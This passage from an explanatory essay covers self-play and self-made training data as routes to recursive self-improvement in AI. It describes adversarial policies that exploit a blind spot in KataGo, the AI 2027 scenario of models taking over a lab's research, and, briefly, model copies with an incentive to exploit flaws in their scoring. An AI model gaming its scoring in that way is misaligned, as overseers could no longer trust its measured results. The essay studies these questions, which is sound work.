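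KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, has errors of this kind. David Wu released it in 2019, and it learns from self-play much as AlphaZero does. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat KataGo.

The attacking program started with a random network and played against a fixed copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, since the aim was to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. When it searched, it used KataGo's policy to predict KataGo's replies. It could query KataGo's network on any position but could not see the network's weights. The researchers trained it first against early, weak versions of KataGo, then against stronger versions and longer searches.

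The first attacker exploited the scoring rules by getting KataGo, playing without search, to pass when ending the game meant losing it. The attacker won 99.9 percent of games. After the researchers barred KataGo from passing early, the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

A new attacker trained against the patched program found a more serious weakness. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The new attacker got KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

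More search helped KataGo, but only slowly. The attacker used 600 simulations per move throughout, and these results are against KataGo without the passing patch:

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 simulations, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million simulations take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. Search probably helps so little because it relies on the same faulty value function. If a simulated line stops before the capture, KataGo evaluates its final position as safe.

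The attacker beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but the attacker plays Go poorly enough to lose to human amateurs. Training the attacker took about 14 percent as much computation as training KataGo, all of it used to find and exploit one weakness.

People can use the weakness too. Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player and one of the researchers, learned the method from the attacker's games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90 percent of the time without a computer's help. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. KataGo is far stronger against ordinary play. The world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, had a two-stone head start when he beat it two games to one in July 2026, according to 观察者网's Chinese news report *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026).

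Other Go programs have the same weakness, according to *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023). Without further training, the attacker won 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, both of which are far stronger than the attacker at normal Go.

### Attempts to repair the blind spot

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began to start 0.08 percent of its self-play games from positions with the ring attack already under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against the newest network, even when KataGo used only 32 simulations per move. But after more training against the repaired networks, the attacker won 47 percent of games when KataGo used 4,096 simulations per move, and 17.5 percent of a small sample of games when KataGo used 100,000.

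In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was KataGo's own defence, which by then had run for much longer and included more kinds of starting position. A new attacker that built larger, elongated rings won 56 percent of games against the May 2024 network, even though KataGo used 65,536 simulations per move.

Another attacker exploited a different flaw in KataGo's December 2023 network. It led KataGo to give away two stones needlessly in a position where the rule against repeating earlier positions then kept it from recapturing. The attacker won 91 percent of games when KataGo used 512 simulations per move, but did less well against longer searches. Longer searches also weakened a ring attack on the same network, which won 65 percent of games at 4,096 simulations and 27 percent at 65,536, according to the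 project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

In the second defence, the researchers spent nine rounds training KataGo against the latest attacker, then training the attacker against the improved KataGo. Each new KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95 percent of games against the attacker used to train it. The last attacker still won 42 percent of games at 65,536 simulations, after training with about a quarter of the defender's computation. A separately trained attacker, with less than 5 percent of the defender's computation, won 81 percent at 512 simulations but only 4 percent at 4,096. The defence therefore made attacks trained with little computation much less effective against long searches, but it did not stop the stronger attacker.

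The third defence used a different type of network. KataGo used a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbouring areas of the board. Wu had suggested that such a network might judge a group's safety by a local rule that fails for large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly, only on its own self-play games. It reached the level of top human players with 32,768 simulations per move. A retrained attacker still won 78 percent of games against the transformer when the transformer used twice as many simulations.

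Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause. A program that plays only against itself may never explore the positions that would expose a mistake both sides share. They don't rule out that a much deeper transformer or another design would solve the problem. *ResTNet* (2024) reports that the original ring attack, which otherwise succeeded about 70 percent of the time, worked much less often against a network combining convolutional and transformer layers. Tseng and colleagues describe that network as more robust but still vulnerable.

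The repairs suggest that self-play is only part of the cause. KataGo learned to handle a particular attack once its training included games with it, so missing experience was part of the problem. But it did not learn the general principle, which an amateur can learn from a short explanation, and a ring of a slightly different shape could defeat it again.

KataGo's developers continued to repair blind spots and misjudged positions through 2025, according to a note on KataGo's *Extra Networks* page. In August 2026, the volunteers who run KataGo's training began moving its self-play to transformers, which are stronger and more efficient than its earlier networks. The results of the third defence give little reason to expect this change alone to remove the blind spot.

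Both research teams suggest training against a varied population of opponents, which might find and exploit mistakes that a copy of the system would share, though this takes more computation. The blind spot did little harm in ordinary use, since professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo for three years before anyone is known to have exploited it. A value function can be wrong about some positions and still support superhuman play, as long as nothing steers the game towards those positions.

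### Learning values without rewards

Every finished game of Go has a reliable result, but many tasks for language models do not. A program that shops on a website can see each page it opens, but it may get no feedback on whether it bought the right item. *Language Models can Self-Improve at State-Value Estimation for Better Search* (Mendes and Ritter, 2025) introduces Self-Taught Lookahead, a method for training value estimates for such tasks without rewards or human demonstrations.

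The system uses two language models. One is the policy, which suggests actions such as clicking a link. The other is the value function, which reads the task and the pages visited so far, writes a short explanation and gives a score for how promising the current page is. Only the value function learns, in three steps:

1. From the current page, the policy suggests several actions. The system tries them and sees which page each one leads to.
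2. The value function scores the new pages, and the highest score becomes the training target for the current page.
3. The system writes a training example that contains the best action, the page it led to, the explanation of that page's score, and the score itself. The value function trains on many such examples.

The second step is a form of bootstrapping that leaves out the reward and uses the highest of several later estimates as the target. After training, the value function no longer needs to try the actions to score a new page. It first writes a likely next action and its result, then gives a score that takes them into account.

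Mendes and Ritter tested the method on WebShop, a simulated shopping site where a program has to find and buy an item that matches a description. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, on about 1,500 examples from 50 shopping tasks. They then used it to choose among actions suggested by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o, two OpenAI models of the time. WebShop does provide rewards, but the researchers used them only to measure the results. Each system had three attempts at each of 500 new tasks:

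| Value function | Success with GPT-3.5's suggestions | Success with GPT-4o's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before training | 26.4% | 25.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B after training | 36.6% | 40.6% |
| GPT-4o | 40.6% | 40.8% |

Human experts succeeded on 59.6 percent of these tasks. The trained model judged pages almost as well as the much larger GPT-4o, at about a fifth of the cost. On questions that required combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, the same method raised the share of correct answers from 56.4 to 61.8 percent.

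Most of the gain came from the text in the training examples. On a smaller set of 50 shopping tasks, the average score, which gives credit for partly suitable purchases, was 70.0 before training. Training on the bootstrapped scores alone raised it to 70.9. Adding the best action and the resulting page raised it to 74.4, and adding the explanations raised it to 78.3.

This helps explain how a model can improve without rewards. The website supplies outside information by showing which page each click leads to. Without it, the model would only be comparing its guesses with one another, and might become more confident in its mistakes. Later pages are also often easier to judge. For example, a product's page may show that it comes in the wrong size when the search results did not. Training then uses that information to update the model's estimate for the earlier page.

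But the website shows only what an action leads to, and the model still has to score how good that outcome is. If it wrongly scores the cheapest product as the best match every time, it will also favor pages that lead to cheap products, and nothing in the training will correct the error. Taking the highest of several scores also makes the training targets too high. Because the search only needs to rank the pages, this does harm only when some pages' scores rise more than others.

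Repeating the process on WebShop brought no further improvement, which Mendes and Ritter attribute to the difficulty of predicting more than one step ahead on a complex website. They had more success with four rounds of training on the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. Results on the puzzles used in training improved through the first three rounds, while results on new puzzles fell at first and then recovered. After training, the small model did at least as well as GPT-4o in the same role. The researchers suggest that the early rounds lacked information from finished puzzles, where the value function's scores are more accurate. With one-step bootstrapping, as in the example of the three positions, that information moves back from the end of a puzzle only gradually.

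## The argument from self-made training data to recursive self-improvement

The loops described so far made programs better at board games, video games and online shopping, but not at designing better training methods. Some researchers and writers expect the same kind of loop to go further in language models and lead to recursive self-improvement. Their case comes down to five premises:

1. A search guided by a network finds better answers than the network gives alone.
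2. Training the network on those answers moves the gain into the network, so its first guesses improve.
3. The cycle can run many times without new human data and without stalling.
4. The cycle works for the broad skills that AI research needs, such as programming, designing experiments and judging which ideas are worth pursuing.
5. A system with those skills becomes better at improving AI systems, so progress speeds up.

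The fourth premise is stronger than it seems, because it requires the first three to hold for a much harder set of tasks as well. A search in Go can compute the result of each move from fixed rules, but a search among possible experiments has to rely on predicted results, and the real ones may take weeks to obtain. Success in Go is therefore only weak evidence that the loop works for research.

The third premise requires the loop to continue only until the system is good enough at AI research to take over much of the work of improving AI.

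People also disagree about how much feedback counts as recursive self-improvement. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, notes that some people use the term whenever a model's abilities help to improve models, while others reserve it for strong enough feedback. The fifth premise requires strong feedback. A model that saves each researcher an hour a week helps to build its successor, but progress may not accelerate. If a model makes research a quarter faster but the next improvement takes a quarter more work than the last, that improvement takes just as long. Researchers use growth models to estimate the balance between faster research and harder improvements.

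### If only some of the premises hold

If one round works but the next adds nothing, developers get a single improvement. The new model can answer in seconds questions that its predecessor needed minutes of search to answer. This is valuable because good answers then take less computation, but the first search limits what the new model can learn. To an outside observer, this single improvement would look the same as the first of many.

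If the cycle continues but improves the model only on tasks like those it trains on, the result is a specialist. AlphaGo Zero became superhuman at Go and could do nothing else. A similarly specialised language model might prove theorems better than any mathematician but be unable to choose which experiment an AI laboratory should run next. Researchers would use it as a tool, and the pace of AI progress would still depend largely on them.

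If the cycle produces systems with the skills of a good AI researcher, progress would probably jump when they joined the work, because a laboratory could run many copies of them. Progress could then continue at a faster but steady rate, or slow down again as discoveries became harder to make. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert comes close to this view in *Lossy self-improvement* (2026). He accepts that self-improvement is real but denies that it leads to a fast takeoff, meaning a very rapid rise in AI capability.

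All five premises together can also be less likely to be true than any one of them. If each has an 80 percent chance of being true given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all five are true is only about 33 percent. Recursive self-improvement could be more likely than that, because AI systems might achieve it in ways the argument doesn't cover.

### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson disagreed early on about what AlphaGo Zero implied for AI in general. They had already debated whether AI capability could rise very suddenly. In the essay that MIRI published in October 2017, Yudkowsky recalled that Hanson expected progress to depend on accumulated knowledge about each field and on specialised components from many companies. If so, a single laboratory could not pull far ahead of everyone else.

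Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo Zero counted against this. People had developed opening patterns and tactics over centuries and taught them to children. AlphaGo Zero used none of this knowledge and played better than its predecessors, which had used it. It was also simpler, and DeepMind did not need a market full of suppliers to build it.

Yudkowsky conceded that AlphaGo Zero was not a general AI and that Go is a closed system in which a program can learn by playing itself, but he argued that people had needed centuries to learn what the program learned in three days. He suggested that Hanson might retreat to the position that the wider world contains many facts that are very hard to learn, however fast an AI thinks, and that humanity has collected them slowly. He wanted people to write this assumption down and watch for evidence against it.

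Hanson replied that he doubted one small system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks as wide as the world economy, though he had always accepted that an economy run by AI could grow faster than today's. He saw AlphaGo Zero as one more simple tool that gives superhuman performance on certain tasks, like algorithms for sorting lists or fitting a line to data. Software that does many things combines such tools in complicated ways, and most of the work goes into combining them, so he thought one more tool was little evidence about whether a handful would ever be enough for software that broad. He considered the complexity of the broadest systems we know, such as the human brain, better evidence, though he acknowledged that neither side could easily prove the other wrong.

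They disagree mainly about breadth, the subject of the fourth premise. Yudkowsky does not defend the whole five-step argument in his essay, since he used the program as evidence of speed, not of self-improvement.

His comparison of three days with centuries is less striking than it sounds because it leaves out the amount of experience involved. At an hour per game, two people would need about 560 years without a break to play the program's 4.9 million training games. The program learned quickly largely because it could play quickly, which is possible only when a computer can simulate the task. This supports the position Yudkowsky imagined for Hanson.

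Language models have since complicated both sides of the dispute. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes reasoning models that operate computers, carry out research projects and break into computer systems. He attributes progress mainly to computing power and sees new algorithms as discoveries made along the way. His account is far from Hanson's picture of separate components for each field. But these models began by learning from an enormous amount of human writing, the kind of accumulated knowledge that Hanson stressed and AlphaGo Zero did without.

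### A model that trains its successor

The pseudonymous writer Gwern applied the idea to language models in January 2025. A few months earlier, OpenAI had released o1, its first reasoning model. A reasoning model writes out many steps before it answers, and can try an approach, detect a mistake and start again. This works as a kind of search, although the model doesn't build an explicit tree as AlphaGo Zero does.

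Gwern argued that much of the point of a model like o1 was to make training data for the next one. When o1 reaches a correct answer after several false starts, its developers can cut out the dead ends and train the successor on the clean solution. The successor then finds such answers more directly and can use its own search for harder problems.

He gave two reasons why developers would keep repeating this. First, even a fairly short search can make a model perform as well as a model hundreds or thousands of times larger, a point he credited to Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, so training on the results is a little like using data from a future model. Second, longer searches with the same model soon bring diminishing returns, so at some point it is more useful to train a better model and search again with that.

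If he was right, labs would have reason to keep their strongest models private, use them to generate data, and sell smaller models trained on that data. The public might never see the intermediate versions, just as Go players never faced a partly trained AlphaZero. The final product could be strong and still need little compute to run, since a well-trained network needs little search to play superhuman Go.

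Gwern cautioned that without evidence of *far transfer*, where training on one kind of task improves performance on very different kinds, the method might be a trick that raises test scores once before progress returns to its usual pace. He was also trying to explain why people at OpenAI had become so optimistic, and said he did not believe they had already built human-level AI.

Far transfer matters so much because a program can check the answers to a great many problems in mathematics and programming, but it can't check most of the decisions made in research. If practice on the checkable problems also improves judgement about research decisions, it can indirectly build the skills that the loop requires. Otherwise, developers have to find an outside source of feedback for each of those skills.

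The question was still open in September 2026, when Pachocki wrote that current training methods generally improve easy-to-measure skills faster than hard-to-measure ones. He still expects, based on OpenAI's internal results, that the current pace of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. That forecast could hold despite uneven progress if the slower skills still improve fast enough, or if AI research needs them less than people suppose.

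### The loop in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed scenario of such a loop. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose models gradually take over its research. In the January 2027 chapter, the model Agent-2 never finishes training. Its weights change every day, partly because it learns from data that the previous day's version generated. By March, three large data centres run copies of Agent-2 to produce training data, and two more update the weights.

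OpenBrain then finds a more efficient way to learn from long and costly solutions. The scenario uses the name *iterated distillation and amplification*, a scheme that the safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed as a way to make AI systems more capable while keeping them aligned with human intentions. It has two steps:

- *Amplification* spends more computing on a model to get better work from it. The model thinks for longer, uses tools or consults other copies, and an equally intensive process selects the best results.
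- *Distillation* trains a new model to reach the same results faster and with less computing. The company then amplifies the new model in turn.

Kokotajlo and colleagues give AlphaGo as their example, with tree search and self-play as the amplification, though the description fits AlphaGo Zero best.

The scenario moves from narrow to broad skills in a single sentence. Early versions of the method had worked for years on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. The models can now verify "more subjective things", such as the quality of a piece of work, well enough for the loop to improve them at many other tasks. This is the fourth premise, and most of the scenario's later events depend on it. A reader who doubts that a model's judgement can replace a sound verifier has reason to reject the scenario from this point on.

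Even in the story, the AI's abilities broaden slowly. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of its next model, Agent-3, which together do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers at thirty times human speed. But the company's algorithms improve only four times as fast as they would without AI. One obstacle is "research taste", or skill at deciding what to study and which experiments to run. It is hard to train because feedback takes a long time to arrive and there is little data. OpenBrain responds by having the Agent-3 copies build new training exercises, in which a thousand copies of the model work together on research problems and receive a score.

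This is a different answer to Gwern's worry about transfer. The company might use the model's programming skill to build environments for practising research taste, even if that skill doesn't turn into research taste by itself. But someone still has to score the practice well, and a thousand copies of the model trying to raise the score have a strong incentive to find any flaw in it.

The scenario also uses a weaker version of the third premise. OpenBrain pays people billions of dollars to record themselves solving long tasks, so its loop does not run on machine-made data alone. This may be enough for the argument, because human data would slow the loop only if each round needed much more of it than the last.

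### Recursion through code, data and groups

In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues consider how AI might advance from artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly the human level, to artificial superintelligence (ASI), which would outperform large organisations of people. They distinguish three kinds of recursion, or ways one round of improvement could help the next, and compare each with a process in human history. Self-made data is one of the three.

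| Recursion through | What improves | Human parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Code and designs | Training programs, network designs, chips | Genetic evolution |
| Data | A stock of reusable work, such as proofs, software tools, notes and model outputs | Culture, passed on in textbooks and tools |
| Groups of agents | The division of labour, which frees resources for more agents and further specialisation | Specialised occupations |

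AlphaZero is an example of recursion through data. Each generation trains on games played by the previous one, and the system reaches superhuman play without changes to its learning algorithm or network design.

Their idea of data includes much more than the games in AlphaZero's training set. Any result counts as data if reusing it saves later effort, whether or not a model trains on it. For example, a language model could look up a proof or run software that an earlier model wrote, and do better work with the same weights.

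Genewein and colleagues also explain that a system's design, set by its code, affects how capable it could become with ideal data and enough computing power, while the data affect how capable it actually is. If this is right, a loop like AlphaZero's can bring a design up to its limit but can't raise that limit. This hardly mattered in Go, because the limit was far above the level of the best human players, but nobody knows where it is for the skills of an AI researcher.

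They think recursion through data may already be under way in language models, because developers are using more computation for each answer and could train the next model on the improved answers. They contrast this with training repeatedly on unimproved output, which can make performance level off or get worse. Recursion through groups is harder to assess. Today's agents are often copies of one general model with different instructions, so they gain more from working in parallel than from real specialisation.

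This classification is broader than the stricter definitions of recursive self-improvement, but choosing a definition doesn't establish whether the fifth premise is true. AlphaZero's training games kept getting better, but its progress did not keep accelerating. In Gwern's account and in *AI 2027*, progress accelerates because the data loop produces a model that is good at research, and that model then improves the code.

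### Whose improvement is it?

Some critics object to the word "self" in "recursive self-improvement". Eryk Salvaggio asks in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) what it refers to, since something has to produce the signal that guides improvement and something has to change that signal when it stops helping. He compares a completely closed loop to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker until only noise is left.

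Existing systems do rely heavily on people. Chen, Wang and Qu surveyed 1,250 papers on self-improving AI and found that nearly all describe loops in which an automatic signal guides the improvement while people check the outcomes. At Anthropic, a team of AI agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week closing 23 percent of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's best. The agents closed 97 percent in a combined 800 hours and designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

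The argument, however, doesn't depend much on the word "self". Genewein and colleagues use it only to mean that the process feeds back into itself, and suggest that "auto-improvement" would do equally well. A laboratory of people and machines can speed up its own progress even if the machines never choose a goal, and Good's intelligence explosion didn't require a machine that works alone either.

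The objection is stronger when it is about speed. If people do a tenth of the work in AI research and can't do it any faster, research as a whole can become at most ten times as fast, even if machines finish everything else instantly. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI reports that people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and it expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the important bottlenecks. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention. Anthropic is more optimistic, arguing that if people need only set directions, and that is less than a tenth of the work, each researcher can steer far more of it than before.

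Tests that people write also become less useful as models approach the top score, whereas an opponent in self-play keeps improving. According to Anthropic, models went from solving a few percent of the problems in SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs, to nearly all of them in two years. Someone then has to write a harder test and decide what it should measure. Genewein and colleagues consider the lack of good tests that keep up with improving systems one of the most plausible practical barriers to recursive self-improvement. As long as people have to supply those tests, the loop can't run at machine speed for long.

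### Improvement without the data loop

AI systems could also improve AI by writing better code, without training on their own solutions, and there is already good evidence of this. By May 2026, Anthropic's language model, Claude, was writing more than 80 percent of the code that the company added to its own software. Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI system. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast on average, and in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. By mid-August 2026, agents at OpenAI were putting in 3.1 working days for every working day of the human research staff.

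The data loop is therefore not necessary for recursive self-improvement, though the five premises, if true, would make it sufficient. Evidence against the loop, such as a finding that it always stalls after a few rounds, would not rule out recursive self-improvement through code.

In practice the two routes are hard to separate. Salvaggio attributes much of the recent gain in programming and mathematics to training that rewards a model for reaching answers a program can verify. A model that writes better training code may therefore owe part of its skill to practice on its own checked solutions. Faster code can in turn reduce the compute needed to generate and check the next batch of solutions. But Anthropic's 80 percent figure shows only that models help to build their successors. It is not evidence that a model can keep improving without new human data, or that practice on checkable problems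 teaches it to choose good research questions.

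## Where the added skill comes from when no human data is added

The third premise of the argument requires the loop to run many times without new human data. A common objection is that a system can't learn from itself anything it doesn't already contain. This objection is based on a theorem called the *data processing inequality*.

### What the theorem rules out

Information theory measures information in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely beforehand. The mutual information I(X; Y) is the average number of bits that someone learns about X by seeing Y. Suppose Y depends on X, and someone computes Z from Y without looking at X again. Then

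I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

In words, processing data can't add information about whatever the data came from. Let X be last Tuesday's weather in Oslo, Y a language model whose training ended a year ago, and Z a million essays that the model writes about Oslo. Someone who reads all the essays still has to guess from the climate whether it rained on Tuesday. A second model trained on the essays is one more step in the chain, so it can't predict the rain any better.

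### Skill as stored computation

In *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good*, Gwern replies that the theorem means less than it seems to, because it does not account for how much computation is needed. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, so someone who has the rules has zero bits left to learn about the best move. But working out that move may take more computation than anyone can perform.

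Arithmetic has the same gap on a small scale. The number 8,633 is the product of two primes, and it fully determines what they are. Finding them by trying each prime in turn takes 24 divisions, but someone who has done this once can remember that the answer is 89 × 97.

Gwern gives the example of a language model that can learn to play very fast chess well, without any search of its own, from games played by the chess program Stockfish. The games contain no new information about chess, because a short search program could derive everything in them from the rules, given enough time. Training stores the results of Stockfish's computation in the model's weights. AlphaGo Zero's training likewise stores the results of its own search in its weights.

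This reply applies to any skill whose right answers follow from what the system already has, including mathematics and much of programming. AI research is a less obvious case. Whether a new training method improves a model also follows from the code and the data, so a computer can in principle find out without collecting data from the outside world, which testing a new drug would require. But the only reliable way to find out may be to train the model, which can take far more computation than playing a game of Go.

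### What a verifier adds

Skill can also come from information outside the model. A verifier's verdict of right or wrong adds one bit if both verdicts were equally likely, and less otherwise. If a model solves a problem in one attempt out of 100, each verdict adds only about 0.08 bits on average, because it is nearly always "wrong". Choosing one of 1,024 samples adds at most ten bits, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

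Ten bits can still have a large effect, because they are exactly enough to make a model always give an answer that it previously gave with a probability of 1/1,024 (log₂ 1,024 = 10). The model supplies the rest of the information in the answer, which may be hundreds of lines of reasoning. But selection works only on answers that the model sometimes produces. An answer with a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ would take 100 bits and more attempts than any computer could make.

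AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its three-day run, and their results contained at most 4.9 million bits of information, or about 0.6 megabytes. Its search ran about 1.6 trillion simulations to produce the training targets for its policy. Most of what the program learned about choosing moves was therefore the stored results of this search.

Verifiers also differ in where their information comes from. A proof checker applies fixed rules of logic, so its verdicts come from computation, as they do in chess. An answer key that people wrote is human data, even if the model is told only whether its answers are right. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) counts a process as self-improvement even if it uses verifiers or teacher models, as long as it runs without continuous human supervision. Many systems that fit this definition receive outside information,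 and the theorem doesn't limit what they can learn from it.

### When checking is easier than producing

A loop gains most from selection when recognising a good answer is easier than producing one. Proofs in Lean, a programming language for formal mathematics, are the clearest case. Mathematicians may need years to find a proof, but once someone has written it in Lean, a program can check that every step follows from the rules.

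Checking that a Lean statement means what its author intended is much harder. In *AuXSpec*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied how to turn programming problems into Lean specifications, which state formally what a correct program must do. Each specification had two versions, one that described the correct output and one that a computer could run on test cases, and the researchers proved that the two agreed. Expert reviewers still found the same misunderstanding in both versions for nine of 300 problems. To notice such an error, a reviewer has to understand the original problem about as well as someone writing a correct specification would.

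Even in chess, checking a move isn't always easier than finding it. A program can instantly confirm that a move is legal, but confirming that no other move is better can take as much search as finding the best move.

### Sharpening

A model can also judge its own answers. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, use the term *sharpening* for training that moves a model towards the answers that it rates highest itself:

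π̂(x) ≈ the answer y with the highest r(y | x)

Here x is a question, π̂ is the sharpened model, and r is a score the original model gives without outside help. In most of the mathematical analysis, r is the logarithm of the probability that the original model assigns to the whole answer.

Search can improve answers because a language model writes one fragment at a time, and the most likely first fragment doesn't always begin the most likely answer. Suppose a model starts with A with probability 0.6 and with B with probability 0.4. After A, two continuations are equally likely, so each complete answer has a probability of 0.3. After B, one continuation has a probability of 0.9, so that answer has a probability of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. A model that always picks the most likely next fragment starts with A and misses the most likely answer. Computing the probability of a given answer is easy, but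 finding the most likely answer can be extremely hard.

In the simplest method, the model writes N answers to each question, keeps the one with the highest score, and trains on those. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of samples that such methods need grows in proportion to

C = the average over questions of 1 / π(y* | x)

where π is the original model and y* is its highest-rated answer. If that answer always has a probability of 1/1,000, C is 1,000. Methods that deliberately explore unlikely answers can avoid this cost if the model's answers have enough structure in common. Exploration doesn't remove the other limit, which is the model's judgement. A perfectly sharpened model gives the answers that it rates highest, whether or not they are right.

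In these experiments, models were often limited more by their ability to pick a correct answer than by their ability to produce one. With 50 attempts, most of the models tested produced at least one correct answer to most questions, but the likeliest attempt was correct for only some of those questions. Training Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, on the chosen answers made it about 19 percent more accurate on competition mathematics than it was when answering normally, but only about 2 percent more accurate on school mathematics. Choosing the likeliest answer sometimes made results worse. Each added word lowers an answer's probability, so the method can favour short answers that leave out useful reasoning.

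Repeating the process with the same kind of score soon stops helping. Once the highest-rated answer has more than half of the probability, the model already finds it by choosing the most likely token at each step, and more rounds don't change which answer is rated highest. Further improvement on the same questions requires a better scoring method or a search that produces better candidates.

### The dispute over pass@k

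Developers often use reinforcement learning to train language models on problems whose answers a verifier can check. The model attempts each problem several times, the verifier marks each attempt right or wrong, and training makes the right ones more likely. Researchers disagree about whether this adds ability or only makes the model more likely to give answers it could already give.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Suppose a test has two problems, and training changes the model's success rates as follows:

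| | Success rate on problem A | Success rate on problem B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model does much better with one attempt but much worse with 256, because it no longer produces the rare correct answer to problem B.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better than the original models with one attempt, but worse with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, an original model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 percent more of the problems than its trained version with 128 attempts each. In another training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent while pass@256 fell.

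Lucky guesses do not explain the result. The researchers read the reasoning behind the original model's correct answers to the hardest school mathematics problems it had solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25. The original model also gave fairly high probabilities to the trained model's solutions, which suggests it could have written them itself. By contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's solutions did better than its original version at every k. This fits the theorem, because the stronger model supplied outside information.

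However, this measure can miss real learning. An untrained Go network that plays at random has some chance of playing a perfect game, so with enough attempts it would match any champion, and AlphaGo Zero would count as having learned nothing. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that randomly generated text would eventually contain the right answer, but reply that their original models needed only a realistic number of attempts to find it.

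Making a model more likely to give correct answers it can already produce can also let it complete longer tasks. If a task takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 20 percent of the time, it completes the task about once in ten million attempts. At 90 percent per step, it succeeds about 35 percent of the time. More reliable steps therefore give the model successful attempts at the whole task to learn from in the next round.

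### Why ordinary training narrows a model

In a common form of this training, each attempt i at a problem gets a learning signal

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / (σ + ε)

where rᵢ is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, r̄ is the average over all attempts at the problem, σ is their standard deviation, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If every attempt fails, every rᵢ equals the average and every signal is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that the model therefore learns nothing from the problems it most needs to learn.

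Most of the learning instead comes from problems where pass@256 is already close to 100 percent. If a model's true success rate on a problem is one in eight, its chance of failing 256 times in a row is about one in 700 trillion. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that training on such problems makes the model favour fewer kinds of solution. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training problems, average pass@1 on two harder tests rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent.

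They also found some gains within the overall decline. Early in training, the model began to solve some problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it stopped solving a larger number of others. Some of these gains may not reflect new ability, because a model with a true success rate of 1 in 256 has a 37 percent chance of failing 256 times in a row.

In a second, more convincing experiment, the researchers trained the model only on problems it had just failed in all eight attempts. They used a version of the method that penalises wrong attempts even when all of them are wrong, which makes those attempts less likely and leaves more probability for others. Pass@256 rose above the original model's on the difficult tests. A refined version raised it from 53.3 to 63.3 percent on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a gain of three problems out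 of 30. On the three larger tests, the refined version beat the original model by less than half a percentage point, if at all.

### Evidence that training can add ability

The first replies to Yue and colleagues changed the length of training or the number of attempts a model makes at each problem. Cai and colleagues cite *ProRL* (2025) as evidence that longer, carefully controlled training can extend the range of problems a model can solve. *BroRL* (2025) instead increases the number of attempts. Its mathematical analysis shows that training can lower the probability of correct answers the model did not sample, and that more attempts reduce this risk. In a simulation, enough attempts eliminated these losses.

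Partial credit can help where a right-or-wrong reward gives no signal. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes families of problems that the original model never solved in testing. Training first rewarded partial progress and later only complete success, and the model suddenly went from failing these problems to mastering them.

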